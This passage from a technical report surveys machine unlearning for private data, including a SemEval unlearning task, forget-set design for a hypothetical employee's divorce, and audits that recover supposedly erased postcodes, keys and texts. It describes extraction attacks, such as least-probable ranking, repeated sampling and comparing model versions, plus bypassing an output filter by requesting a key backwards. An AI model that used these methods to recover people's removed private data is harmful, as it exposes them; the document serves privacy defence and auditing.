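The task was to make a model forget roughly half of the documents of each kind and keep the rest. Teams submitted programs, which the organisers ran on documents the teams had never seen. The organisers then asked the resulting models to complete the documents and answer questions about them.

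Twenty-four teams sent in more than 100 submissions. On the larger model, the top three teams removed nearly everything they were supposed to, scoring at least 0.90 out of 1 on every kind of document. They differed more in what they preserved. In each cell below, the first number measures how closely the model could still complete the documents it was meant to keep, and the second is the share of questions about them that it answered correctly.

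| Team | Stories | Invented biographies | Wikipedia biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AILS-NTUA (first) | 0.49 / 0.76 | 0.995 / 0.99 | 0.56 / 0.84 |
| ZJUKLAB (second) | 0.67 / 0.53 | 0.95 / 0.80 | 0.82 / 0.70 |
| YNU (third) | 0.90 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.98 | 0.75 / 0.97 |

All three teams preserved the invented biographies best. Ramakrishna and colleagues attribute this to the short, factual answers in that task. The fourth-placed team's model answered fewer questions about the invented biographies than about either of the other kinds, so the pattern also depends on the method.

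The final score combined these results with a test of general knowledge and a membership inference attack, which tries to tell from the model's loss whether a text was in its training data. The attack's accuracy score, AUC, is 0.5 for pure guessing. The organisers converted it with

membership score = 1 − 2 × |AUC − 0.5|

so that 1 is the best result. ZJUKLAB scored only 0.048, which means an AUC of either 0.976 or 0.024. In both cases the attack could separate the forgotten documents from unseen ones almost perfectly. The organisers take this to mean that traces of the information remained. But the score would be just as low if unlearning had made the documents suspiciously improbable, which would also mark them as something the model once contained. The team's own paper, *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025), argues that this score and the text-overlap measure are not enough to judge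 whether unlearning has succeeded.

AILS-NTUA won by combining gradient ascent on small chunks of the forget set with ordinary training on a larger amount of text that the model was meant to retain. However, the model's general-knowledge score fell from 49.4% to 44.3%, and it reportedly produced garbage after certain prompts. None of the documents contained a contextual secret. The stories were prose, but their characters were invented.

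### Facts that support one another

Identifiers are largely independent of each other. Alice's phone number doesn't follow from her home address, so a model that has lost the number can't reconstruct it from what remains. But facts expressed in prose, such as the family relationships described earlier, can often be inferred from one another.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *UIPE*, give the example of a patient whose diabetes a model can still infer from his regular insulin. To test the effect, the team invented 12 people with ten attributes each. For every attribute they wrote one question and answer to forget and another that was logically related to it. They then compared three models:

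- The first learned both sets and unlearned only the targets.
- The second learned and unlearned only the targets.
- The third learned and unlearned both sets.

The first model recalled more of the targets than the other two. Wang and colleagues conclude that it reconstructed them from the related facts. This is plausible, but the related questions may also have reinforced the targets during training, which would make them harder to remove even if the model did no reasoning.

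Entanglement can also affect which questions still elicit an unlearned fact. Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, unlearned the Harry Potter books and facts about US senators in four models. They scored each question by the people and things it named, giving more weight to those closely connected to the central figures. Before unlearning, models answered high-scoring questions correctly more often, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. The correlations were weaker but still positive after training the models to give generic replies, and negative (−0.14 to −0.25) after gradient ascent with a KL penalty.

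The team then rewrote low-scoring questions to name more connected people and things while asking for the same fact. This raised the share of correct answers from 11% to 69% after the generic-reply method, but lowered it from 13% to 4% after gradient ascent with the penalty. If private facts behave similarly, a tester would need both kinds of question, because a model might reveal Alice's divorce when a question mentions Bob and the children after the generic-reply method, but when a question mentions only her after gradient ascent.

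### A forget set for Alice's divorce

Suppose a company has fine-tuned a model on staff messages, including the three about Alice. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) explains why a forget set of only those three messages may be too small. The paper distinguishes removing the influence of particular examples, which it calls untraining, from removing everything the examples represent, which is what Alice has requested.

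A forget set can be too narrow or too wide. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured both errors in *Confess What You Know*. They taught a model ten facts about each of 20 invented authors. In one run, they used gradient ascent to remove only five of the ten. In another, they expanded the forget set with five facts about each author that the model had never learned. The table shows the average probability of the correct answer after 60 updates.

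| Facts | Before | Five learned facts in the forget set | Five unlearned extras added |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the forget set and learned | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Learned about the same authors, but left out | 0.996 | 0.624 | 0.382 |
| About other authors, to be kept | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |

In the first run, the omitted facts faded hardly more than facts about unrelated authors, so forgetting did not spread to the rest of what the model had learned about the same person. Adding facts the model had never learned barely improved the removal of the real targets but did much more damage to everything else. The experiment used gradient ascent without a retain term, so better methods should do less harm. The results also cover only separate facts about a person, so a close paraphrase of a fact may fade with the original.

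For Alice, the possible mistakes look like this:

| Forget set | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Only Alice's message to Bob | The model may still say "She's getting a divorce" or "Alice is single now". |
| Every sentence that names Alice | The model also loses her job and the existence of her children. |
| Every sentence about divorce or custody | The model gets worse at explaining divorce law and discussing other people's divorces. |
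| Guesses about a court date or a lawyer's name | The model never learned these details, so trying to remove them only does damage. |

A better set could start with the three messages and paraphrases of them, then add several types of question. *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* (2026) lists useful types for an invented fact about where someone works. For Alice, these would include a direct question ("Is Alice married?"), a sentence to complete ("Alice and her husband are…"), a question about a related fact ("Is Alice single now?"), a request for a summary of her life, and a reversed question ("Which of my colleagues is getting divorced?"). Whoever builds the set should first run each question and drop any whose answers reveal no more about Alice than about invented colleagues.

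The retain set matters just as much. CodeEraser can lower the probability of an API key because that string has no other use, but "divorced" is an ordinary word that the model still needs. The retain set should therefore include closely matched sentences, such as "Beth is getting divorced", "Alice is getting promoted" and "Courts decide custody when parents cannot agree". The KL penalty suits these sentences better than ordinary training because it only keeps the model's predictions close to what they were, whereas ordinary training on the sentence about Beth would teach the model a false rumour.

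Training should stop when the model says that Alice is divorced about as often as it says so of similar invented people, the baseline measured in the earlier test. If it never says so about Alice but sometimes does about everyone else, the difference hints at what was removed. None of the methods above stops at this baseline automatically, so the tester has to check during training. Nobody seems to have tested this whole procedure on private messages.

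### Starting from a name or a description

Several methods published in 2026 are meant to build the forget set automatically. Kim and colleagues' method, CONFS, needs only a person's name. It prompts the model for information about the person, splits the answers into single facts and prompts it with follow-up questions about them. It then turns the facts into questions and keeps the questions that the model answers consistently.

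On TOFU, CONFS with NPO cut the average probability of the correct answers from 0.99 to 0.44. Using the original training questions instead cut it to 0.32 but did more damage to the model's knowledge of other authors. CONFS was better than the two other automatic methods at avoiding facts the model had never learned, but by the paper's own measure these still made up 54% of its forget set. CONFS uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to sort the facts and write the questions. For Alice, this would mean sending whatever the model reveals about her to another company.

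MAGE, the method in *From Anchors to Supervision* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), starts from a person's name or a one-line description. It asks the model about the person many times and keeps the people, places and events that come up often. It repeats this for each of them to build a map of connected memories. It then uses the map to write questions whose answers the model should forget, and others about neighbouring subjects whose answers it should keep. The requester doesn't have to hand over a document that contains the secret, and it is harder to slip someone else's data into a removal request.

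Li and colleagues tested MAGE on invented authors and on famous people. With NPO, the model's score on questions about the famous people fell from 68 to 33 out of 100, but its scores also fell from 69 to 40 on neighbouring subjects and from 41 to 17 on general trivia. With gradient ascent, MAGE did much less damage to this other knowledge, but the score on the famous people fell only to 54.

Both methods rely on the model revealing the facts when it is prompted with the name. That works well for a singer who appears on millions of web pages, but a model may have memorised facts about hundreds of people called Alice and mention one Alice's divorce only when a prompt resembles the original conversation. Neither method would find the secret in that case.

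Searching the training data for text that matches a request can lead unlearning to affect works that should be kept. Jha and colleagues used a keyword search to build forget sets for songs and books. After unlearning, six models could reproduce an average of 21% fewer passages from the requested works and 23% fewer from works they were supposed to keep.

Some studies do use real medical records, but they remove something other than a patient's story. *REMEDI* (Sharma and Chunchu, 2026) tests unlearning in models that infer diseases from hospital data, and finds that better forgetting makes the models less useful. *Parameter-Efficient Token Embedding Editing for Clinical Class-Level Unlearning* (Ait Hou, Borad and colleagues, 2026) almost completely removes a model's ability to assign one class of label to clinical notes, while changing only 0.19% of the weights. Removing a whole class would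 not suit a hospital that wants a model to forget one patient's illness, because the model still needs to recognise that illness in everyone else.

The evidence therefore supports unlearning for credentials and other exact strings, especially when the owner can check each one afterwards. For Alice, a hand-built forget set is worth trying if the company can't retrain the model. The company should first try it on a copy of the model and repeat the earlier test for her secret. Even if the copy passes, someone might still be able to recover the information later.

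## Checking that the information is gone

After editing or unlearning, a test usually shows that the model no longer produces the secret when asked. This does not show whether somebody can still recover the secret in another way, whether anyone else's information has become easier to extract, or whether the model still works.

The answer to the first question depends on what an attacker has access to. Some attackers can only type questions into a chatbot, while others have the model's weights, sometimes from both before and after the removal. As in the extraction tests, the best comparison is a model trained in the same way but without the secret.

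### Answers at the bottom of the ranking

*On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Hu, Tian and colleagues, August 2026) tested whether five unlearning methods erase personal details or only hide them. The researchers invented 400 people, each with a year of birth, a blood type, a Canadian postcode and a nine-digit social insurance number. They worded a question about each detail in four ways, which gave 6,400 question-and-answer pairs. They fine-tuned models until these had memorised the answers, then applied the unlearning methods to a few of those answers.

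The auditors had the model's weights and knew the format of each answer. They considered only characters that fit the format, such as the ten digits where a postcode has a digit. After gradient ascent with a KL penalty, the model answered postcode questions with nonsense and got a perfect score for forgetting. But the auditors recovered up to 97% of the postcodes by taking the least probable character that fit the format at each position.

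Suppose, for example, that the correct digit is 7, and the model gives it a probability of 0.99 before unlearning. Each update of gradient ascent lowers that probability. The wrong digits also become rare as the output turns to nonsense, but they don't become as unlikely as 7. Each might end up with a probability of one in 100,000, and 7 with one in a billion. An ordinary test would find no digits in the output, but 7 would still be identifiable as the least likely of the ten.

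The 97% is the share of characters that were correct in a small test, which requested five people's postcodes in four ways each. That is about 116 of 120 characters, which luck can't explain because random guessing would get only about 7% right. Hu and colleagues also fine-tuned a model without the forgotten data, and reversing the ranking didn't improve its postcode answers.

Models trained to refuse were just as weak. Refusal training doesn't make the right answer less probable, so for these models the auditors took the most probable permitted characters. An error of 0% means that they recovered the information in full.

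| Detail | Error when asked normally | Error in the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Blood type | 85% | 10% |
| Year of birth | 82% | 3% |
| Postcode | 47% | 13% |
| Social insurance number | 53% | 33% |

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) resisted these audits better, probably because it stops lowering an answer's probability once the answer is unlikely. But it also removed less of the information to begin with, and a wider search still came closer to the true postcodes than random guesses did.

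Earlier work found that compressing an unlearned model, by storing its weights with less precision, could restore general knowledge. Compression alone recovered little in this study, so results for general knowledge may not carry over to personal details.

Exposure, the score used earlier to detect memorisation, would miss an answer pushed to the bottom of the ranking. It counts from the top, so a secret in last place scores almost zero, which looks like perfect removal. A removal test therefore has to check both ends of the ranking. The same problem could affect Alice's marital status, which, like blood type, has only a few possible values.

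### Edited facts within twenty guesses

Edited models have similar problems. Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) demonstrated this early on in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted from LLMs?*, using ROME, the single-layer editing method described earlier. They deleted one fact at a time and counted it as recovered if the answer appeared among 20 candidates.

A short list of candidate answers can do harm if it includes the sensitive information, because an attacker can try 20 passwords one after another or harass someone through several possible email addresses at once. A person who asked for a work address to be deleted would also not be satisfied if the model reliably listed it among 20 candidates.

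The auditors recovered 38% of the deleted facts from GPT-J's intermediate layers. They converted the hidden state at each layer into a ranking of tokens, and the old answer often still ranked highly before the edited answer replaced it in later layers. Rephrasing the question, which requires no access to the weights, recovered 29%. Extending the edit to the intermediate layers reduced recovery from those layers to 2.4%. Adding paraphrases to the edit didn't prevent recovery through rephrased questions unless the edit was strong enough to damage other knowledge.

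These were general facts that a model may have read many times, and some answers, such as the name of a country, are fairly easy to guess in 20 tries. The percentages may therefore be too high for a secret that appeared only a few times. The 20-candidate rule also suits keys and phone numbers better than a divorce, because a list of 20 possible life events can include divorce without revealing anything about Alice.

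### One leak in many answers

Many tests look only at the model's single most probable answer, while deployed chatbots usually choose among likely tokens at random. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measured how much this matters. If a tester samples n answers and c of them reveal the secret, the estimated chance of at least one leak in k answers is

leak@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

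where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. With 4 leaks in 200 answers, only 2% of single answers reveal the secret, but the chance of at least one leak in 64 is 79%.

In nearly every setting, the measured leakage rose sharply with the number of answers. One reason is that the first token of a secret can be unlikely, but once random sampling produces it, the model completes the rest with high confidence.

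One of the paper's examples is a question about the new number of a bus route to Hel in Poland, formerly route 666. Three unlearned models gave no hint of the new number in their most probable answers but produced it, 669, within 64 attempts. So did a model retrained without the article, which may have guessed, since 669 is close to 666. Under a rule that allows no correct answers, a model that was never trained on the article would therefore have failed.

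### Traces inside the model

A model can also retain information that never affects its output. The last step turns a score z for each token into a probability, and adding the same amount a to every score changes nothing:

e^(zᵢ + a) / Σ e^(zⱼ + a) = e^(zᵢ) / Σ e^(zⱼ)

If a trace of the secret shifts the model's scores for all possible next tokens equally, no question will reveal it, but somebody with the weights can still read it from the hidden state. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (September 2026), Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues made this argument and tested it on real models.

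Researchers trained a small decoder for each layer to answer questions from that layer's hidden states. They used 80% of the questions whose answers the model was meant to forget for training, and the other 20% for testing. One question asked in which year Paul O'Grady hosted Elton John's stag party. After unlearning with NPO, the model answered 2004, but a decoder attached to an earlier layer gave the correct year, 2005.

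The team also trained the unlearned models for 75 more updates on a small part of the forgotten news articles. The table gives scores out of 100. SimNPO is a simplified form of NPO, SAM is a version designed to resist retraining, and PARS is the team's method, which trains the model to defeat the decoders.

| Model | Reciting forgotten articles | Reciting them after 75 updates | Best of 64 answers to questions |
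|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 56.3 | – | 96.4 |
| NPO | 0.3 | 41.5 | 90.9 |
| SimNPO | 13.9 | 78.9 | 92.0 |
| SAM | 0.0 | 41.3 | 83.3 |
| PARS | 0.9 | 26.8 | 80.6 |

NPO and SAM would appear to have worked almost perfectly if the table had only its first column. However, the second column may include articles that the 75 updates used, and without a retrained model for comparison, the table cannot show how many of the answers in the last column are guesses. The PARS paper's introduction reports an 82.7% cut in leakage over 64 answers about invented authors in the TOFU dataset, but its results show a fall from 84.3 to 73.7, or 13%.

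Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, did include a retrained model. They measured how well a simple classifier could predict from the hidden states whether a text had been in the forget set. The maximum is one bit of information. For a Llama model, 0.41 bits remained after gradient ascent, 0.08 after RMU (which disrupts the hidden states directly) and 0.002 after retraining. The near-zero result for retraining suggests that the classifier was detecting real traces of the texts and not just differences in style.

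These traces show that a text was in the forget set but don't reveal its content. RMU did best by this measure, but in Reisizadeh and colleagues' test on TOFU it leaked more over 64 answers than the original model (96.7 against 84.3). The two studies used Llama models of different sizes, so the results don't strictly conflict, but a good score on an internal measure can't replace questioning the model.

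### Comparing the versions before and after

Owners often keep the old version of a model in case they need to restore it, and anyone who downloaded an open model may still have a copy. Someone with both versions can learn more by comparing them than from either alone, since text that is much less probable in the new version is likely to be what was removed.

In *Breaking the Gold Standard*, Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) found that using the old and new versions of a model together can recover more removed text than using the old version alone, even when the new version was not trained on that text. They fine-tuned models on a dataset to make the old versions, then deleted a tenth of the data and fine-tuned the original models on the rest to make the new ones. They then tried to complete each deleted text from its first half. For Llama-2 7B on MUSE, a benchmark of news and books, the new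 version completed 1.3% exactly, the old version 38.4%, and both together 43.8%. For the smaller Phi-1.5, using both raised the figure from 10.1% to 22.4%.

The new model leaked very little by itself, so the retraining worked. Most of the Llama leakage came from the old model, and comparing the two models added more where the old one had memorised the text only partly.

Unlearning leaves clearer traces than retraining. *TRACE* (2026) reconstructed unlearned text without being given the start of any passage. Unlearning mainly changes the embeddings of tokens in the text it processes, so comparing the model's embeddings before and after unlearning gives a list of words that were probably in that text. The method then arranges these words into sequences to which the original model assigns much higher probability than the model after unlearning does.

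The recovery method extracted 95% of the MUSE texts exactly from Llama-2 7B after NPO unlearning when the researchers had removed eight texts at a time, and 74% when they had removed 128. The models had first been trained on the texts several times, which makes memorisation stronger than for a passage seen once. Fine-tuning the original model again without the removed texts greatly reduced recovery, though a small fraction still came out word for word. Adding noise during unlearning also reduced recovery, but weakened the unlearning.

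For a small removal, a list of the words whose embeddings changed most may be enough to reveal what was removed. If a company unlearned only the three messages about Alice, the list could include "Alice", "divorced" and "custody". The company should treat the old version as if it still contained the secret, and delete it or restrict access to it. If the old version is already public, publishing the new one could show people what to look for in the old one.

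### Effects on other people's data

Removing one person's data can expose another's. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, the researchers prompted a fine-tuned GPT-2 model 25,000 times and collected the email addresses it produced. They deleted those addresses from the data, fine-tuned the original model again and repeated the same prompts. The new model produced addresses that the first one had not. It took four such rounds before the prompts yielded no more addresses.

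Deleting a random tenth of the addresses also made others extractable. To check whether this was due to chance, the researchers fine-tuned five models again on the unchanged data. In all five trials, the models with deletions revealed more new addresses than the models trained on unchanged data. The first model had already given the newly exposed addresses unusually high probabilities, so they were close to extractable from the start.

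Adding more people's addresses to the training data has a similar effect. When the researchers doubled the number of addresses in the data, the number they could extract rose from 57 to 283. Some of the increase came from addresses that were already in the data, and in the most extreme case about 7.5 times as many of these were extracted as before. Shared names seem to be an important cause. The researchers found 177 addresses that became extractable only later in training. When they removed the later text with matching names, only 10 of these became extractable.

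The deletion experiments used retraining, so they don't show whether unlearning also exposes other people's information. But they mean a clean test result for one person can become outdated when someone else's data enters or leaves the training set.

Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, found a milder effect. In one dataset, retraining a model without some images raised the share of remaining images that an attack correctly recognised as training data from 80% to 91%. The attack reveals only that an item was in the training set, which could still be sensitive if the set came from a clinic. Only one of the four models they tested was a language model.

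A removal can also make a model wrong about something nobody asked it to forget. Models represent more concepts than they have separate dimensions for, so even unrelated concepts can overlap. In *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (November 2026) deliberately chose removal requests that overlapped with other targets, including medical terms and demographic groups. A language model graded the factual accuracy of the unlearned models' answers from 0 to 1. In the worst case, accuracy on demographic groups fell from 0.85 to 0.28.

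Across all settings, accuracy fell by an average of 0.33 for the targets and 0.08 for unrelated subjects. According to the paper, ordinary requests could cause such drops by accident, but random requests of the same size lowered accuracy on the targets by only 0.05. Serious damage therefore seems unlikely to happen by accident, though a malicious requester could cause it.

Repairing the damage can partly undo the removal. In one test on general facts, the team's repair method raised accuracy on the damaged targets from 0.50 to 0.80, close to the original 0.84. Accuracy on the subjects the model was supposed to forget also rose, from 0.38 to 0.59, which reversed almost half of the removal.

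### Does the model still work?

A general benchmark can miss damage to knowledge closely related to the removed material. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) therefore tests three kinds of text: the target, related text that the model should keep, and general text. It measures perplexity, which is high when a model assigns low probability to the words in a text.

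After RMU removed hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge from a Llama model, perplexity rose about 10,000-fold on the target text and about 100-fold on related text. It did not rise on general text, so a check on general text alone would have found no damage.

Removal with RMU changed the model's sensitivity to the target text by 7.05%, to related text by 6.04% and to general text by 0.24%. The difference between the target and related text is within the margin of error, so there is little evidence that the change was specific to the target.

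For Alice, the related material is everything that must remain answerable under her specification. A company that tests only general knowledge could conclude that its model is fine even if the model can no longer explain custody rules.

### Marking answers about a contextual secret

A program can mark answers about a postcode because a postcode has one correct value. Alice's divorce can be described in many ways, so measures based on shared words can badly misjudge an answer about it. One common score is the share of the reference words that appear in the answer in the same order. If the reference is "Alice is getting divorced", the answer "Alice is not getting divorced" scores 100%, while "Her marriage has ended" scores zero.

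An entailment score is better because it measures whether a reader would infer the secret from the answer. But for statements such as "Alice is single now", that inference depends on what the reader already knows. The marker, whether a person or a model, therefore needs the list of forbidden statements from the specification and a description of what an ordinary acquaintance knows.

Facts that legitimately remain are a harder problem. A model that never saw the three private messages could still infer the divorce from public text, such as the wedding announcement and the later profile. If the unlearned model's answers reveal the divorce as often as that model's do, the company has removed the influence of the messages but hasn't hidden the divorce.

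Hu and colleagues avoided this problem by testing details that can't be inferred from one another. In Alice's case, the tester needs to compare the model with one trained without the messages, to check whether their influence is gone. The tester also needs to ask the model about Alice and about invented colleagues, to check whether it still answers differently about her. Alice probably cares more about the second check.

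### An acceptance test for the API key

An acceptance test sets a pass mark before anyone sees the results. The version below extends the earlier extraction tests, but its numbers are invented and no study has tested the whole procedure.

| | API key | Alice's divorce |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 30 openings from files that contained the key | 8 questions, half of them never used in unlearning |
| Variations | 20 more openings with rewritten code or an added document | Five wordings of each question, 40 in all |
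| Samples | 300 per opening, 15,000 in all | 300 per wording, 12,000 for each model |
| Comparison | A model trained without the key, plus 99 decoy keys | A model trained without the messages, plus 20 invented colleagues |
| Pass mark | No output contains eight consecutive characters of the key, and its rank is less extreme than that of at least one decoy | The share of revealing answers is within one percentage point of both comparisons, and no wording gives 17 or more extra |

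Both tests also need questions about 200 other people or strings, asked before and after the removal, and a check on related knowledge.

Eight matching characters are strong evidence of a leak, because even if every output contained a random 32-character key, a match that long would occur by chance in only about one test in 450. For the rank check, the tester records each key's most extreme rank, high or low, across the 50 openings. If the real key left no trace, it has a one in 100 chance of being the most extreme of the 100 keys.

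Suppose none of the 15,000 outputs leaks. The earlier calculation for 300 answers extends to any number of outputs n, and gives the highest leak rate p that the test can't rule out with 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Outputs without a leak | Upper limit on the rate | Possible leaks in a million similar requests |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 15,000 | 0.02% | 200 |

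The last row applies only to the 50 openings tested, and drawing more samples from them would not show whether other prompts leak. Even if the 50 were a random selection from everything users type and none leaked, up to about 3/50, or 6%, of prompts might still leak. That estimate would not cover attackers, because they don't choose prompts at random.

The limit also rises if the marker misses leaks. If it recognises only 80% of them, the limit becomes 3/(0.8n), or 0.025% for 15,000 outputs. The developer can't adjust the unlearning until the model passes and then cite that result as evidence, so some prompts should stay unused until the final test.

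The calculation covers only people who question this version under the same settings. If outsiders will have the weights, the tester should add the internal audits described above. If customers will fine-tune the model, the tester should repeat everything on a copy that has been trained a little further.

### An acceptance test for Alice's divorce

The 3/n rule doesn't suit Alice's case, because even a model that was never trained on the information sometimes guesses that her marriage has ended. If 4% of its answers contain that guess, the chance that none of 300 answers does is about five in a million, so finding none would suggest that the information had been removed.

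Suppose 480 of the comparison model's 12,000 answers (4.0%) state that Alice's marriage has ended, and 504 of the unlearned model's 12,000 answers (4.2%) do. The difference is 0.2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 0.5, so the true difference for these questions is probably no more than 0.7, which is within the one-point limit. The unlearned model would fail if it gave 660 such answers (5.5%) or none, because both rates are more than one point from 4.0%.

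The average could still hide one revealing question. If a single wording gave 60 revealing answers out of 300 instead of the expected 12, the overall share would rise by only 0.4 points. The limit of 17 extra answers catches this. If both models give revealing answers only by chance, at the same 4% rate, the limit will wrongly fail the unlearned model about once in 100 tests.

The second comparison is with the invented colleagues. If about 4% of the model's answers about them state that their marriages have ended, Alice doesn't stand out. But if the rate in both models is 30% for Alice and 4% for the colleagues, the models are inferring the divorce from something other than the messages, and further unlearning of the messages won't help.

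Even a pass is little evidence of what somebody could recover from the weights. Reisizadeh and colleagues trained their decoders on hundreds of forgotten questions, but Alice's secret appears in only three messages. To give the auditors enough examples to train and test a decoder, a company could plant messages about 50 invented people before fine-tuning, then unlearn half of them together with Alice's. If the decoder could still recover the invented people's news, the company should assume that somebody with the weights could recover Alice's too.

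## What to do when the weights cannot be cleaned

If a model fails its acceptance test for an API key, revoking the key is usually a better remedy than another round of unlearning. The model may go on producing the string for years, but the service will no longer accept it. Alice can't revoke the news of her divorce, so she has to rely on retraining, controls around the model, or the law.

### Revoking the key

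Revoking a key removes it from the service's list of valid keys, which disables every copy at once. Ayrey's *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets* reports 221,303 working credentials in public training datasets, one of which had spread to 1,131 datasets. Nobody could delete that key from all those datasets and every model trained on them, but its owner could make all the copies harmless by revoking it.

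Many owners leave leaked credentials active. Truffle Security's *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* (2026) reports that 88% of 10,616 leaked keys for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, still worked when the company rechecked them in August 2026. All of them had worked when its scanners first found them. Among the working keys whose age the company could read, the median age was five years. GitGuardian's *State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), which covers many kinds of credential, reports that nearly 70% of those that worked in 2022 still worked in January 2025, and over 64% still worked in January 2026.

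Both companies sell tools for dealing with leaked credentials, and their figures leave out anything they can't test. According to GitGuardian, 46% of critical secrets have no automatic validity check. Many of the working AWS keys seem to give access to abandoned experiments, since the median account spent three cents a month, but 768 of the keys gave full control of a company's account.

eSecurity Planet's *Thousands of Leaked AWS Access Keys Are Still Active* (2026) points out that removing a key from a repository, or switching to a new one, doesn't necessarily revoke the old one. Keys stay valid partly because owners confuse these steps with revocation, and partly because teams fear that replacing a key will break a working system. To avoid that, the owner can create a new key, move every program over to it and then disable the old one.

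Issuers can revoke or restrict leaked credentials without waiting for the owner to act. Hugging Face automatically revokes its own access tokens when a customer on its Enterprise plan publishes one. AWS restricts keys that it detects in public, but Truffle Security found 929 restricted keys that could still be used to log in.

Other secrets are harder or impossible to replace:

| Secret | What its owner can do |
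|---|---|
| API key, password or access token | Revoke or change it, and the memorised copy stops working. |
| Private encryption key | Replace it for new messages. Anyone who copied the old messages can still read them with the old key. |
| Phone number or email address | Change it, with some inconvenience. |
| US Social Security number | Apply for a new one, which the authorities issue only in exceptional cases. |
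| Diagnosis, divorce or plan to close a plant | Nothing, because the information is itself the secret. |

### Retraining without the secret

The most reliable way to remove a secret that nobody can revoke is to delete it from the training data and train the model again. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, use this as their standard for removal. Training involves chance, so the same data can produce many different models, and the definition therefore compares probabilities. If D is the rest of the data and d is the record to remove, then for every set S of possible models,

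Pr[training on D and d, then removing d, gives a model in S] = Pr[training on D gives a model in S]

Differential privacy doesn't meet this standard, because each record keeps a small influence on the model.

Retraining meets the standard only for text somebody has found, so the new model could still learn about Alice's divorce from one missed message. The developer also has to withdraw the old model, because comparing the two versions can expose what changed.

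*Unlearning in LLMs*, a survey from January 2026, calls even partial retraining prohibitively expensive for models with billions or trillions of weights. This is a fair objection for a large model trained from scratch, but a company that has fine-tuned somebody else's model can go back to the original and repeat only the fine-tuning, leaving out the three messages.

Bourtoule and colleagues designed a cheaper form of retraining, called SISA, which works as follows:

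1. Divide the training data into separate shards, so that each record is in exactly one of them.
2. Train a separate model on each shard. Add the shard's data in slices, and save a copy of the model before each new slice.
3. When a deletion request arrives, return to the last saved copy that had not seen the record, and retrain only that model from there.
4. Answer queries by combining the models' outputs, for example by majority vote.

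The team tested this with 20 shards of 50 slices each:

| Task | Deletion requests | Speed-up over full retraining | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying shopping records | 8 | 4.63 times | Under 2 percentage points |
| Recognising house numbers | 18 | 2.45 times | Under 2 percentage points |
| Recognising objects in ImageNet photographs | 39 | 1.36 times | 19.45 percentage points |

Starting from a model already trained on other data can greatly reduce the loss in the last row. The gain from sharding disappears once there are about three times as many requests as shards.

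Repeated secrets also use up the gain quickly. If n copies of a secret fall into 20 shards at random, the average number of models to retrain is

20 × [1 − (19/20)ⁿ]

This comes to 2.9 models for the three messages about Alice, but 18.5 for an API key in 50 files. A company could help Alice by keeping each team's messages in one shard, but that would not help with a key that strangers have copied across the web.

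These experiments used classifiers. A language model built this way would have to combine predictions from 20 models for every token, and each model would have been trained on only a twentieth of the text. *SoK* (2026), another survey, also notes that using more shards means less retraining for each deletion but more models to train and maintain. Some later methods need less computation because they retrain only adapters, small add-ons to a model.

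*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes a design for language models that has several alternative feed-forward parts, called experts, and a router that chooses which experts process each token. Each data owner trains one expert on its own documents while the shared public model stays frozen. To remove a dataset, the operator drops its expert and the matching row of the router, with no further training.

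The largest version has 37 billion weights. The team built experts for seven kinds of text, including news, code and Reddit posts, and the combined model scored 41% higher on average than the public model alone. Dropping an expert therefore makes the model less capable.

The guarantee covers a whole dataset, so dropping an expert trained on all staff messages to remove three of them would be excessive. The company could instead retrain that one expert without the three messages and put it back. Neither step would help if the shared public model had also been trained on the secret. *Pristine Models* (2026) describes modular pre-training. Like gradient routing, this method requires someone to designate the material in advance, and nobody would have thought to designate Alice's divorce. All these designs have to be in place before training, so they cannot help with an existing model.

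### Blocking and refusing

An operator who can't retrain can still control what users see. The simplest control compares each answer with a list of forbidden strings. For a 32-character API key, the operator can store a hash instead of the key itself and compare it with the hash of every 32-character stretch of the output.

An output filter stops the model from printing a memorised key in its usual form, but a user can get around it by asking for the key backwards or with a space after every character. The filter can undo the tricks its designer thought of, but revoking the key is simpler and makes it useless however a user extracts it.

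Filtering answers against a list of strings would do little for Alice, because her secret has no fixed wording. The operator could have a second language model check each answer against her removal request. The operator would then have to protect the list of forbidden statements in one more place, and the second model would have to judge several answers together, because answers that are harmless alone can reveal the secret when combined.

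Developers can also instruct or train the model to refuse certain questions. It should refuse questions about any private individual's marriage, because refusing only those about Alice's would reveal that there is something to hide. Refusal also leaves the information in the weights, where audits like those described earlier could recover it.

Anyone who has the weights can run the model without these filters, so the filters suit a company that offers a model as a service and keeps the weights to itself.

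### Steering a model away from memorised text

Steering changes the model's internal activity while it writes and leaves the weights alone. Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, built a version that acts only where the model seems to be reciting. They first compare the model with a reference model that has seen less of the text in question. For each token, they compute

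ω = log P_model(token) − log P_reference(token)

In the sentence "Alice's phone number is 555-0142", both models give the word "is" a high probability, so ω is close to zero there. Only a model that has memorised the number gives its digits a high probability, so ω is high for them.

From the tokens with high and low values, the method calculates two directions in the model's hidden state h. The probe u detects likely recitation, and the steer v pushes the model away from it. In the basic version, the hidden state becomes

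h′ = h − β(u·h)v, if |u·h| is above a threshold

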